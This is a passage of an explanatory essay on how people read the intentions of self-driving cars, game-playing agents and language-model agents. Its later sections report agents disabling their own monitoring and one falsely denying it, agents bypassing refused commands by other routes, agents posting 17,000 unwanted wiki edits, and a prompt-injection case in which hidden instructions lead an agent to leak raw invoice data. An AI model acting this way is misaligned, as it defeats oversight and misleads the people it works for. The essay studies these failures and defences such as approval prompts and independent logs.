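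The safety record and the freeway ban are consistent, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be dangerous near road workers, whom it rarely encounters.

Crash totals are also a poor measure of whether people can tell what a car is about to do. If Waymo's cars had confused someone once every 1,000 miles, they would have done so 270,000 times in those 270 million miles. The injury figures would leave out every encounter in which someone braked, waited or jumped back in time, as the family at the curb did.

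The Assembly paper cites a University of California, Berkeley survey in which 72.5% of people riding in automated vehicles trusted the vehicles' safety, compared with 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. Passengers choose to ride, so they probably trusted the cars more to begin with. But they also know where the car is going, which people outside don't.

Rear-end collisions come closer to measuring readability, because they often happen when the driver behind didn't expect the car ahead to slow down. The Assembly paper cites a study in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022. They make up about 30% of all crashes that US police record.

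A higher share of rear-end collisions doesn't prove that automated cars get hit from behind more often. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, including 30 rear-end collisions, and automated cars have 24 over the same distance, including 14 rear-end collisions. The share is 58% for automated cars and 30% for human drivers, even though the automated cars have fewer than half as many rear-end collisions. Companies also have to report minor bumps that human drivers often settle without calling the police.

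Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, provides more direct evidence. NHTSA investigated the company after complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason, and several of the cars had been hit from behind. The agency closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled its software to correct the miscalculations behind the braking.

A driver who expects the car ahead to stop reacts sooner. In a 2000 review of braking research, Marc Green put the reaction time at about 0.75 seconds for a driver who expects to brake and 1.5 seconds for one who is surprised. Suppose two cars are traveling 15 meters apart at 15 meters per second (34 miles per hour), and the first brakes to a stop. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 15 meters for every second the driver behind takes to react. A driver who expected the stop ends up almost 4 meters short of the car ahead, but a surprised driver hits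 it, because avoiding it would take a gap of 22.5 meters.

The driver behind would usually get the blame for following too closely, so a company that checked only whether its car had broken a rule would find nothing to fix.

California has begun to collect data on such braking. Companies must report when a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour brakes harder than 5 meters per second per second for half a second or more and slows by at least 3 meters per second. They must also report what the software was braking for. But the rule applies only to cars operating under a testing permit, so it leaves out the taxis that carry paying passengers.

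### Measuring surprise

Waymo researchers have worked on a more general measure. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Azadeh Dinparastdjadid, Isaac Supeene and Johan Engström used a machine-learned model to assign probabilities to the ways a road scene could develop. They then compared what a road user actually did with the model's predictions.

The obvious measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of what happened. It has a flaw. If a car has eight equally likely options, each scores 3 bits, although an observer who had no idea what to expect shouldn't be surprised by any of them. One of the researchers' measures deals with this by comparing what happened with the likeliest alternative:

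surprise = log₂(p of the likeliest outcome / p of what happened)

With eight equally likely options, this score is always zero. Suppose instead that a driver is following another car toward a green light and thinks there is a 90% chance it will drive on, a 9% chance it will slow gently and a 1% chance it will brake hard. Gentle slowing then scores 3.3 bits and hard braking 6.5.

The same arithmetic applies to stop signs. On a street where four out of five drivers roll through, a full stop scores 2 bits of surprise for the driver behind and a rolling stop scores zero. The law requires the more surprising action. This is a drawback of strict compliance, but a small one, because any driver approaching a stop sign should be ready for the car ahead to stop.

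A surprise score depends on whose expectations the model represents. A model trained on ordinary traffic might give a low score to the acceleration that startled Schreiber, because its training wouldn't reflect his expectation that a Waymo would hang back. The score also doesn't measure whether a surprising action is good or bad. Braking hard for a child running into the road will score high, even though the car should do it. Driving past a stopped school bus would score zero if every car on the street did it.

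Low surprise is also closer to predictability than to legibility, so a company would still need to check whether people can infer the car's next move.

A rulebook could include a rule against surprising others, with the surprise score measuring the size of the violation. Engineers could rank this rule below avoiding collisions, so the car would still brake for the child, and above saving a few seconds, so it would signal before changing lanes. It is harder to decide whether the rule should rank above a traffic law.

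### Obey the rule, follow the habit or change the rule

The case for strict compliance depends on who decides the exceptions. A pedestrian can know the law without knowing which company built the car in front of her or which software version it runs. Tesla and Waymo each decided privately that their cars could sometimes break public rules, and most people learned of it from the news. A company's misjudgment about an exception also affects every car running its software, while a human driver's affects only one. The recalls over school buses and construction zones show how hard it is to get even the intended priorities right.

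But strict compliance gives a car no guidance when rules conflict, as they may behind the delivery truck, and does little to resolve a standoff at a four-way stop.

Supporters of matching local driving habits focus on the people around the car. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' expectations, including "formal and informal traffic rules". They argue that this makes traffic safer and more efficient and helps human drivers understand and accept automated cars. As the rear-end example shows, a car that behaves as expected can prevent a crash without breaking any law.

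Their definition doesn't specify whether formal or informal rules take priority when they conflict. Drivers' habits are a good guide where the law leaves room for judgment, as in much of what Waymo calls assertive driving, such as how firmly to pull out when it is the car's turn or how large a gap to leave. They are a poor guide when a rule protects someone who can't easily protect herself, as with the bus in Austin. The stop sign falls between these cases. A rolling stop harms nobody if the intersection really is empty, but it saves only a second or two.

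If nearly everyone breaks a rule and little harm follows, the rule may be the problem. Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982. A state could likewise replace some all-way stops with yield signs or roundabouts, or let any driver cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck when the way is clear. The law would then match what people expect drivers to do again, and legislators would have made the exception in public instead of a product team making it in private. But legislatures are slow, laws differ between states, and people may not notice the new rule for years. An exception only for driverless cars would be worse, because everyone else would have to recognize those cars and remember the exception.

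New rules can also make people's intentions easier for cars to read. California now lets local emergency officials send companies an electronic order to keep out of an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The cars then don't have to interpret a fire engine parked across the street. Such an order probably wouldn't have helped the officers on Interstate 280 much, because their traffic break was moving down the freeway.

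## Game-playing agents with human partners

In a cooperative computer game, researchers can put one agent in the same situation with 60 different strangers, which is hard to do with an experimental car at an intersection. The agent and its human partner earn a shared score, which drops if they misread each other. Agents usually learn such games by reinforcement learning, playing repeatedly and favoring whatever earns points. In self-play, the agent's practice partner is a copy of itself.

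Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why it works less well for cooperation. If an agent prepares for a perfect opponent and the opponent makes a mistake, the agent does better than it expected. In one of their examples, it gets 7 points instead of 3. But if it counts on a perfect partner, it may choose a move that would earn them 8 points together but earns only 1 if the partner does something else.

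Agents that train with copies of themselves also develop private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. The choice of colors was arbitrary, so nobody outside the training run could guess the meaning. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that once two copies have found a convention that works, neither has a reason to try another. The agent therefore gets no practice with partners who don't know the convention.

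### Onion soup for two

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers trained one agent by self-play and another in a small population of agents that practiced together. A third practiced with a model of human play. To build that model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a neural network to imitate them.

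Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, with each person paired with one of the three agents. The agent that had practiced with the human model outscored the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the rest. Its overall lead over each was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it outscored pairs of people. The researchers excluded 41 games from this analysis in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the agent's lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

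One failure happened in a kitchen with two pots, where the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one. People used both, so while a person was filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for them to deliver the soup from the top one. The agent that had practiced with the human model used either pot, depending on the situation.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to go around a particular direction for each part of the task. When a person came from the other direction, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way.

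People learned to work around these habits, which probably inflated the self-play agents' scores. Pedestrians in Sion similarly compensated for the shuttle by stepping aside.

An agent can also misjudge what its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice but a person might prefer to make tomato soup. An agent that had practiced only with partners who made onion soup spoiled the person's plan.

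### Ten levers

Recording people is one way to avoid private conventions, but *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that needs no human data. The paper illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If both choose the same lever, they get 1.0 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they get nothing.

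Nothing distinguishes the nine better-paying levers from one another, so a player who picks one of them can only hope that the other picks the same one:

- Expected payoff if both choose at random among the nine: 1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11
- Expected payoff if both choose the odd lever: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Strangers should therefore choose the lever that pays less, and this would be true even if it paid only 0.12. Self-play never leads to this choice, because two copies of an agent can settle on one of the nine other levers and earn 1.0 every time.

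Other-play builds the stranger's problem into training. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' strategies and J their expected score. Self-play looks for the strategies that maximize J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximizes

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the identical levers. A plan for both players to pull lever 3 scores 1.0 in self-play. In other-play, the partner's "lever 3" is equally likely to be any of the nine, so the plan scores 0.11. No relabeling affects the odd lever, which still scores 0.9.

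This protects an agent from conventions its partner doesn't share, but it can also discard useful ones. If people tend to pull the leftmost lever, an agent that ignores position can't take advantage of that. Similarly, a self-driving car that treated left and right as interchangeable would ignore the American convention of driving on the right.

### Hints a stranger can understand

Hanabi is a harder test. Players build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and they share information through a limited supply of hints about color or number. A perfect score is 25, and the game ends early after three misplayed cards.

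Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then paired each agent with itself and with the others trained the same way. Two of the methods also trained the agents to predict whether a card was playable.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
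| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column are almost identical, so a developer who tested agents only with themselves would miss the problem.

The researchers then had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, but that success didn't carry over to people.

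Other-play doesn't remove every private convention. For Hanabi, the relabelings were swaps of the card colors. One agent learned to use a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colors are swapped.

A player can avoid private codes by choosing hints based on what a stranger would infer from them. Suppose a partner holds a red 1 and a red 4, and nobody has played a card yet. The hint "red" points to both cards and leaves the partner unsure which to play. The hint "1" points to a single card, and every 1 is playable at the start. Like the robot arm's bent path, the hint "1" is more legible because it fits the intended meaning much better than it fits the alternatives.

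Some hand-written "intentional" agents combine an explicit model of the human player with conventions observed in human play. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), they averaged 15 points with people, compared with 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

Off-belief learning reaches a similar result by training. A first-level agent takes hints literally and doesn't try to work out why its partner gave them. A second-level agent assumes that its partner plays like a first-level agent, and so on. The meanings that hints acquire are much less arbitrary because they build on the literal ones. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) found in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* that fourth-level agents averaged 24.2 points with themselves and 23.9 with separately trained versions.

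### High scores and preferred partners

People don't always prefer the agents they score best with. Siu and colleagues had 241 people each play Hanabi with two of eight agents and rate them as teammates. With an agent that moved at random excluded, the correlation between the team's score and the rating was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings. The other-play agent was rated fairly low, about the same as a hand-written one, even though it had the best average score with a wide range of other AI agents and other-play had improved scores with people in 2020.

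Obvious blunders may matter beyond their effect on the score. Siu and colleagues estimate that if an agent discards cards it knows to be playable one percentage point more often, its rating falls by 9 points on a 35-point scale. This is an extrapolation, because in the AI-only tests no agent except the random one discarded such cards in more than about 0.5% of its moves. But people could also press a button to mark questionable moves. In 43% of the cases where they marked a card the agent had played, the agent had known that the card was unplayable.

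Jha and colleagues found a clearer difference between which agents scored well in Overcooked and which ones people preferred. They trained agents by self-play in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had suggested this experiment in 2019, expecting that an agent would have to learn more general behavior if it couldn't memorize one kitchen.

Eighty people played in two kitchens that these agents had never seen. They scored highest with a rival agent, E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. But they rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and these agents bumped into people less often. The researchers suggest that getting out of people's way can lower the score, and so can adapting to a person whose plan is poor.

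By November 2026, one agent had outperformed the others on both measures. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens and the practice partners together, and included partners saved early in training, which played badly. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which required it to anticipate its partner's moves.

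In a test with 73 people in the same two kitchens, the agent scored significantly higher than five other agents, including one trained by the method of Jha and colleagues. People also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. In tests with AI partners, it adjusted to their skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was competent, but finished filling another pot if the partner was weak, so that they would get at least one soup.

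The result suggests that developers don't have to choose between a high score and a partner people like. But Zhang and colleagues' test with people left out E3T, the agent that had scored highest in the 2025 study. The test also used only two small kitchens, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

### Agents that know what words mean

Language models learn from human writing, so they might share people's conventions from the start. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, guesses which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees them 5 overall, or she can signal without giving up any points by leaving a lamp on or off.

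If q is the probability that Bob interprets the lamp as Alice intends, the expected value of signaling and guessing is 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10. This is more than the 5 from paying only if q is above 75%. Without an agreed code, q is about 50%, so Alice should pay, which is equivalent to choosing the odd lever.

Many of the models signaled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that either code would be arbitrary, then chose "on" to mean cat because people "usually" meant that. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the "natural" meaning of "on" was dog.

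When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it paid to show the animal only about 5% of the time, down from 75%. But it had no consistent code to share with its copy, and turned on the lamp no matter which animal it saw.

Most of the models date from late 2025, but newer ones were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol paid to show the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid to show it more often when they reasoned for longer.

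Familiar words can help agents coordinate, but they can also add a source of disagreement. In a separate hint game, language-model agents matched the scores of people in earlier research and used the same kinds of inference. The researchers also had models write programs to play a variant of the lever game in which one lever had a reward of 1.01 and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher reward. Either choice would be sensible if the partner made it too.

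Hayler and colleagues also tried a version of other-play in plain language, telling the agents to avoid any action that relied on a convention they could swap for an equivalent one. With this instruction, agents in the animal game consistently paid to show the animal. The instruction reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games that gave partners time to develop a convention together, it made agents keep choosing the safe option.

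### Agents that talk

An agent can also say what it is doing instead of relying on a code. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 30 people sort objects into bins with a language-model agent. Each partner knew only some of the rules about where the objects belonged. One version of the agent could ask about the rules and share them, and another could do neither. People needed about as many steps with either version but found the silent one more confusing. A silent agent that doesn't know all the rules has to guess, and its partner can learn little about its plan from a guess.

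Talking may help less when partners can see everything. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) describes an Overcooked agent that speaks when it is too uncertain about who is doing what. In simulations where agents could see the whole kitchen, it did about as well as a silent agent. When part of the kitchen was hidden, the silent version took 59% longer on average. There were only six simulations for each combination of conditions, and they assumed that talking took no time, which wouldn't be true with a busy human cook.

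Overcooked can also show players what an agent is likely to do next, much as an external display does on a car. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version that draws arrows along the agent's predicted path. Because the prediction can be wrong, a person who relies on the arrows without watching the agent could be misled, like the pedestrians who trusted the light band in Leeds.

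Talking doesn't guarantee that an agent will understand its partner. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs of people exchanged text messages while working together to copy a route onto a map. Afterwards, they reviewed each of their actions and recorded their own reasoning and what they had thought their partner intended. The researchers tested six language models on the resulting 2,987 actions and found that the models had limited ability to infer what people had been thinking.

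## Language-model agents at work among people

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. The agent can describe its whole plan in ordinary words, so it doesn't need private conventions like those that game-playing agents develop.

People see very little of what a language-model agent does. When a woman asks one to sort out her invoices, she sees a few lines of text while it opens dozens of files in the background. A pedestrian who doubts a car's display can look at the car, but she can't read the agent's intentions from its actions, so she has to rely on what it tells her.

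The agent also affects people who never hear from it. The person who instructs it is its principal, while the owner of a website it visits and a colleague whose document it edits are bystanders. Bystanders usually don't see the principal's instructions or the agent's plan.

Li and colleagues classify messages about an agent's intentions by what they communicate, when and how. The content can be the agent's current state, its reasons or its next steps. The timing depends on whether the message concerns an immediate action, a short sequence of steps or the overall goal. The message can reach people by sight, hearing or touch. Their examples are a delivery drone that beeps as it descends, a factory robot that makes a worker's wearable device vibrate before they drill together, and a car that projects two possible routes onto the road. The same questions apply to the main ways a software agent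 can show its intentions:

| | What it communicates | When | How | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Before it starts | A list, which people can sometimes edit | Principal |
| Approval request | One action | Just before that action | A prompt with buttons | Principal |
| Progress report | What the agent has done and what got in its way | During or after the work | A written message | Principal |
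| Identifying label | That the visitor is an agent, and perhaps whose | On contact | Text sent to a website, or a notice to a reader | Bystander |

Progress reports fit the scheme least well because the scheme has no category for what an agent has already done. People can usually see what a drone has done, but a software agent's past actions are as hidden from them as its future ones.

### Editing the plan first

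*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's work if they can edit its plan. It analyzed results from 248 people, recruited online, who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan. About half of those who could edit the plan, and about half of those who couldn't, could check and correct each action before the agent carried it out, which made four groups.

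People's involvement made a significant difference to the results in three tasks:

| Correct results | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent had to make two exchanges, but its plan put both into one step. It performed only one action per step, so it always missed one exchange unless somebody split the step, which few people did. The alarm plan was already correct, and some people's edits spoiled it. The trip plan was also correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could fix this only by checking its actions.

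The researchers also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Between 75% and 97% of each group judged the plan correctly in the three tasks that began with a good plan, but only 3% to 27% did in the three that began with a flawed one. People mostly trusted whatever plan they saw, and being able to edit it didn't make them better judges.

A plan in plain words can be easy to read and still hard to check, because the reader has to know how the machine will carry it out. To spot the mistake in the currency plan, participants had to remember from the tutorial that each step triggered only one action. People watching the robot HERB had a similar problem, because they couldn't predict its reach without knowing which movements were efficient for its body.

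The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and participants could earn only a few pence from each good plan. Newer agents probably write better plans, so people would have fewer mistakes to fix and would be more likely to make a good plan worse by changing it. The remaining mistakes might also be harder to find.

### Approval fatigue

An approval request should be easier to judge than a plan because it concerns a single action, but an agent may ask for approval dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

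Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The difference doesn't prove that users are careless with single actions. Most of those actions are routine, and rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for changes.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, who were told it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

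The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. Since August 2026, an automatic check has replaced most approval requests by default for many customers, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests, but points out that it would still have let 11% through.

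Smaller studies also suggest that many people don't read the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative (some involved both).

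An agent that asks about everything makes its important questions less useful, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a prompt takes 10 seconds to answer, and an unwanted action would take 10 hours to repair. If people caught every unwanted action when prompted, a prompt would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the action was unwanted exceeded 1 in 3,600. If they catch only 17%, the chance has to exceed about 1 in 610, and if they catch 5%, 1 in 180.

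### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will accomplish. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

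The researchers had 80 volunteers review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
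| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

According to the last version in the invoice example, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. People had to decide for themselves whether this broke the user's restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests both with the full log and with the consequence spelled out.

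The volunteers were probably also more alert than ordinary users, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe and they had only 12 to review. If an agent made 100 requests a day and each took 33 seconds to check, its user would spend 55 minutes a day on them. Detailed prompts therefore make sense only for actions that could do serious damage.

People can also state their wishes in advance. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that offered limited permissions and let people set standing rules, such as allowing emails only to addresses at their own company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred the new system. With a standing rule, the agent doesn't have to ask about every email, and the user knows more about what to expect.

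### When people want to hear a confirmation

An agent can also ask whether it has understood a request before it acts. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) points out that "It's dark in here" may be a request to turn on a lamp if said in the evening, or to open the curtains if said in the morning. A robot that guesses saves the person a question, but if it guesses wrong, she has to notice the mistake, undo it and explain again.

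The researchers had 32 people work with a robot that handed them objects. The participants stocked the shelves of a pretend grocery store in one task and prepared a pretend injection for a critically ill patient in the other. For half of them, the robot said what it had understood and asked for confirmation before acting, while for the rest it just acted. In each half, the robot interpreted requests correctly for eight people and misread them in plausible ways for the other eight. A second robot also made three scripted indirect requests in each task, so that everyone saw how the first robot handled them.

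People felt that they and the robot understood each other when it interpreted the requests correctly. Asking for confirmation had no reliable effect on this feeling, but people reported putting more effort into communicating with the robot that asked. The statistics for effort may be unreliable, because four of the seven main estimates have the same tiny standard error (0.002), which can be a sign that the calculation failed.

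The interviews are more informative. In the grocery task, many people found the questions unnecessary, and one wanted to "press a skip button". In the medical task, people welcomed them, even when the robot had already understood correctly. One participant whose robot never asked for confirmation began questioning it before important steps to make sure it would pick the right powder.

This supports asking when a mistake would be serious and acting without asking when it would be minor. But people in the study could see the robot reach for the wrong box and correct it. A software agent's mistake may stay hidden until it has done damage, so the agent has more reason to ask.

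### Permission nobody meant to give

An agent can also interpret its instructions so literally that it does something nobody would expect. In October 2026, OpenAI described how two of its own agents had weakened systems it uses to detect misbehavior (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

The first agent was repairing a testing system when it turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The second agent was moving a program to a new setup. It removed the program's monitoring to match the example it was following, then told the user it had not.

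Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but they interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. A program without monitoring did match the example more closely. Whoever asked for a search without messages presumably wanted the agent not to bother people while it searched. That instruction didn't mention alerts and applied to a different task, so turning them off was barely rule-correct, even though an alert is literally a kind of message. It was not predictable, because nobody who knew the agent was repairing a testing system would have expected it.

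People interpret instructions much as they interpret actions, by working out what goal would explain them. An agent can do the same by considering why someone would give an instruction and whether its planned action would surprise that person. If the answer is unclear and the action would weaken a safeguard, asking the person first takes little time. Engineers could also rank protecting safeguards above following routine instructions, as a rulebook for self-driving cars ranks its rules, so that an agent needs explicit permission to weaken a safeguard.

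According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI has not yet determined whether the agents did this because they were overzealous in following instructions or because they tended to evade monitoring. The company had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring turned off.

Which explanation is correct matters because clearer instructions could help an overzealous agent, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring might find a loophole in any instruction. The second agent's false denial is harder to explain as excessive obedience, since no reported instruction called for it, though the agent may have lost track of what it had changed.

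Agents can also misread refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes someone who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent carried on by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. Someone who refuses a command often means to rule out its result, but the agent may treat only that command as forbidden. The study notes that agents can do more than the task called for while staying within their permissions, and suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for those that can't.

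### Whether to believe what an agent reports

The false denial is an extreme case, but a report can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an agent can't find one of the files it needs and summarizes the others without mentioning the problem. The reader will assume that the agent had all the files, because a human assistant would usually mention a missing one.

Training can encourage such omissions, because a model penalized for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

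A report is useful only if the agent would have written something different if things had gone wrong. Suppose an agent removes a safeguard in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and denies it in 5 of those 10. In the other 990, it correctly reports that the safeguard is in place. A user who reads that the safeguard is in place has a 5 in 995 (about 0.5%) chance of being misled, so the report has only halved the original 1% risk. If the agent always denied removing safeguards, its reports would not reduce the risk at all.

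A more reliable approach is to check the agent's report against a record that the agent doesn't write. Hossain and colleagues designed their software to record the actions an agent takes and which files each new file comes from. The software bases its description of the consequences on this record, and users can open the entries behind each statement. The software also checks that the agent carries out the action a person approved. Users can therefore check the agent's behavior much as a pedestrian can watch the car itself, though people who overtrust a display can neglect to do so.

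The software also misses some violations. In a separate test without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it automatically blocked suspicious actions, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. A missed violation won't appear in the description, so the person approving the action may feel more confident than they should.

### Agents on other people's websites

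Plans, approval requests and progress reports all go to the principal, so they don't help the people whose websites an agent uses. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior.

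If the posts had been labeled, the wiki's owner could have seen that an agent had written them and whom to contact. The 17,000 unwanted posts would still have been unacceptable, but they would have been easier to stop.

Amazon and Perplexity have been in a public dispute since November 2025 over Perplexity's AI tool, which can shop on Amazon for its users (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's visits as a person's visits through an ordinary browser, and wanted the agent to identify itself. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer.

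A lower court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from making purchases on the site. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it on August 4, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking laws. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court's reason was that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site.

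Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its decision in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers bar such agents. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a ruling on a preliminary injunction, in which the court assesses who is likely to win before it decides the case. A decision about who may access a website also doesn't settle whether an agent must identify itself there.

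Disclosure laws don't clearly settle it either, because they mainly protect people communicating with a machine. California prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. These laws could matter if a shopping agent negotiated with a human seller by email, but they fit poorly when the agent only clicks through a store's pages.

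A label identifying AI agents would help a store respond to them appropriately. For example, when an agent orders a medicine whose product page warns that it is unsafe for children, the customer may not have seen the warning. A store that knew its visitor was an agent could ask the customer to confirm the order before completing the sale.

But a label also makes it easy for a store to turn agents away or show them higher prices. Some residents of robotaxi cities similarly take advantage of cars they recognize as driverless. The appeals court worried about excluding Perplexity's agent altogether, saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer to their users if it also limited what stores could do with the information.

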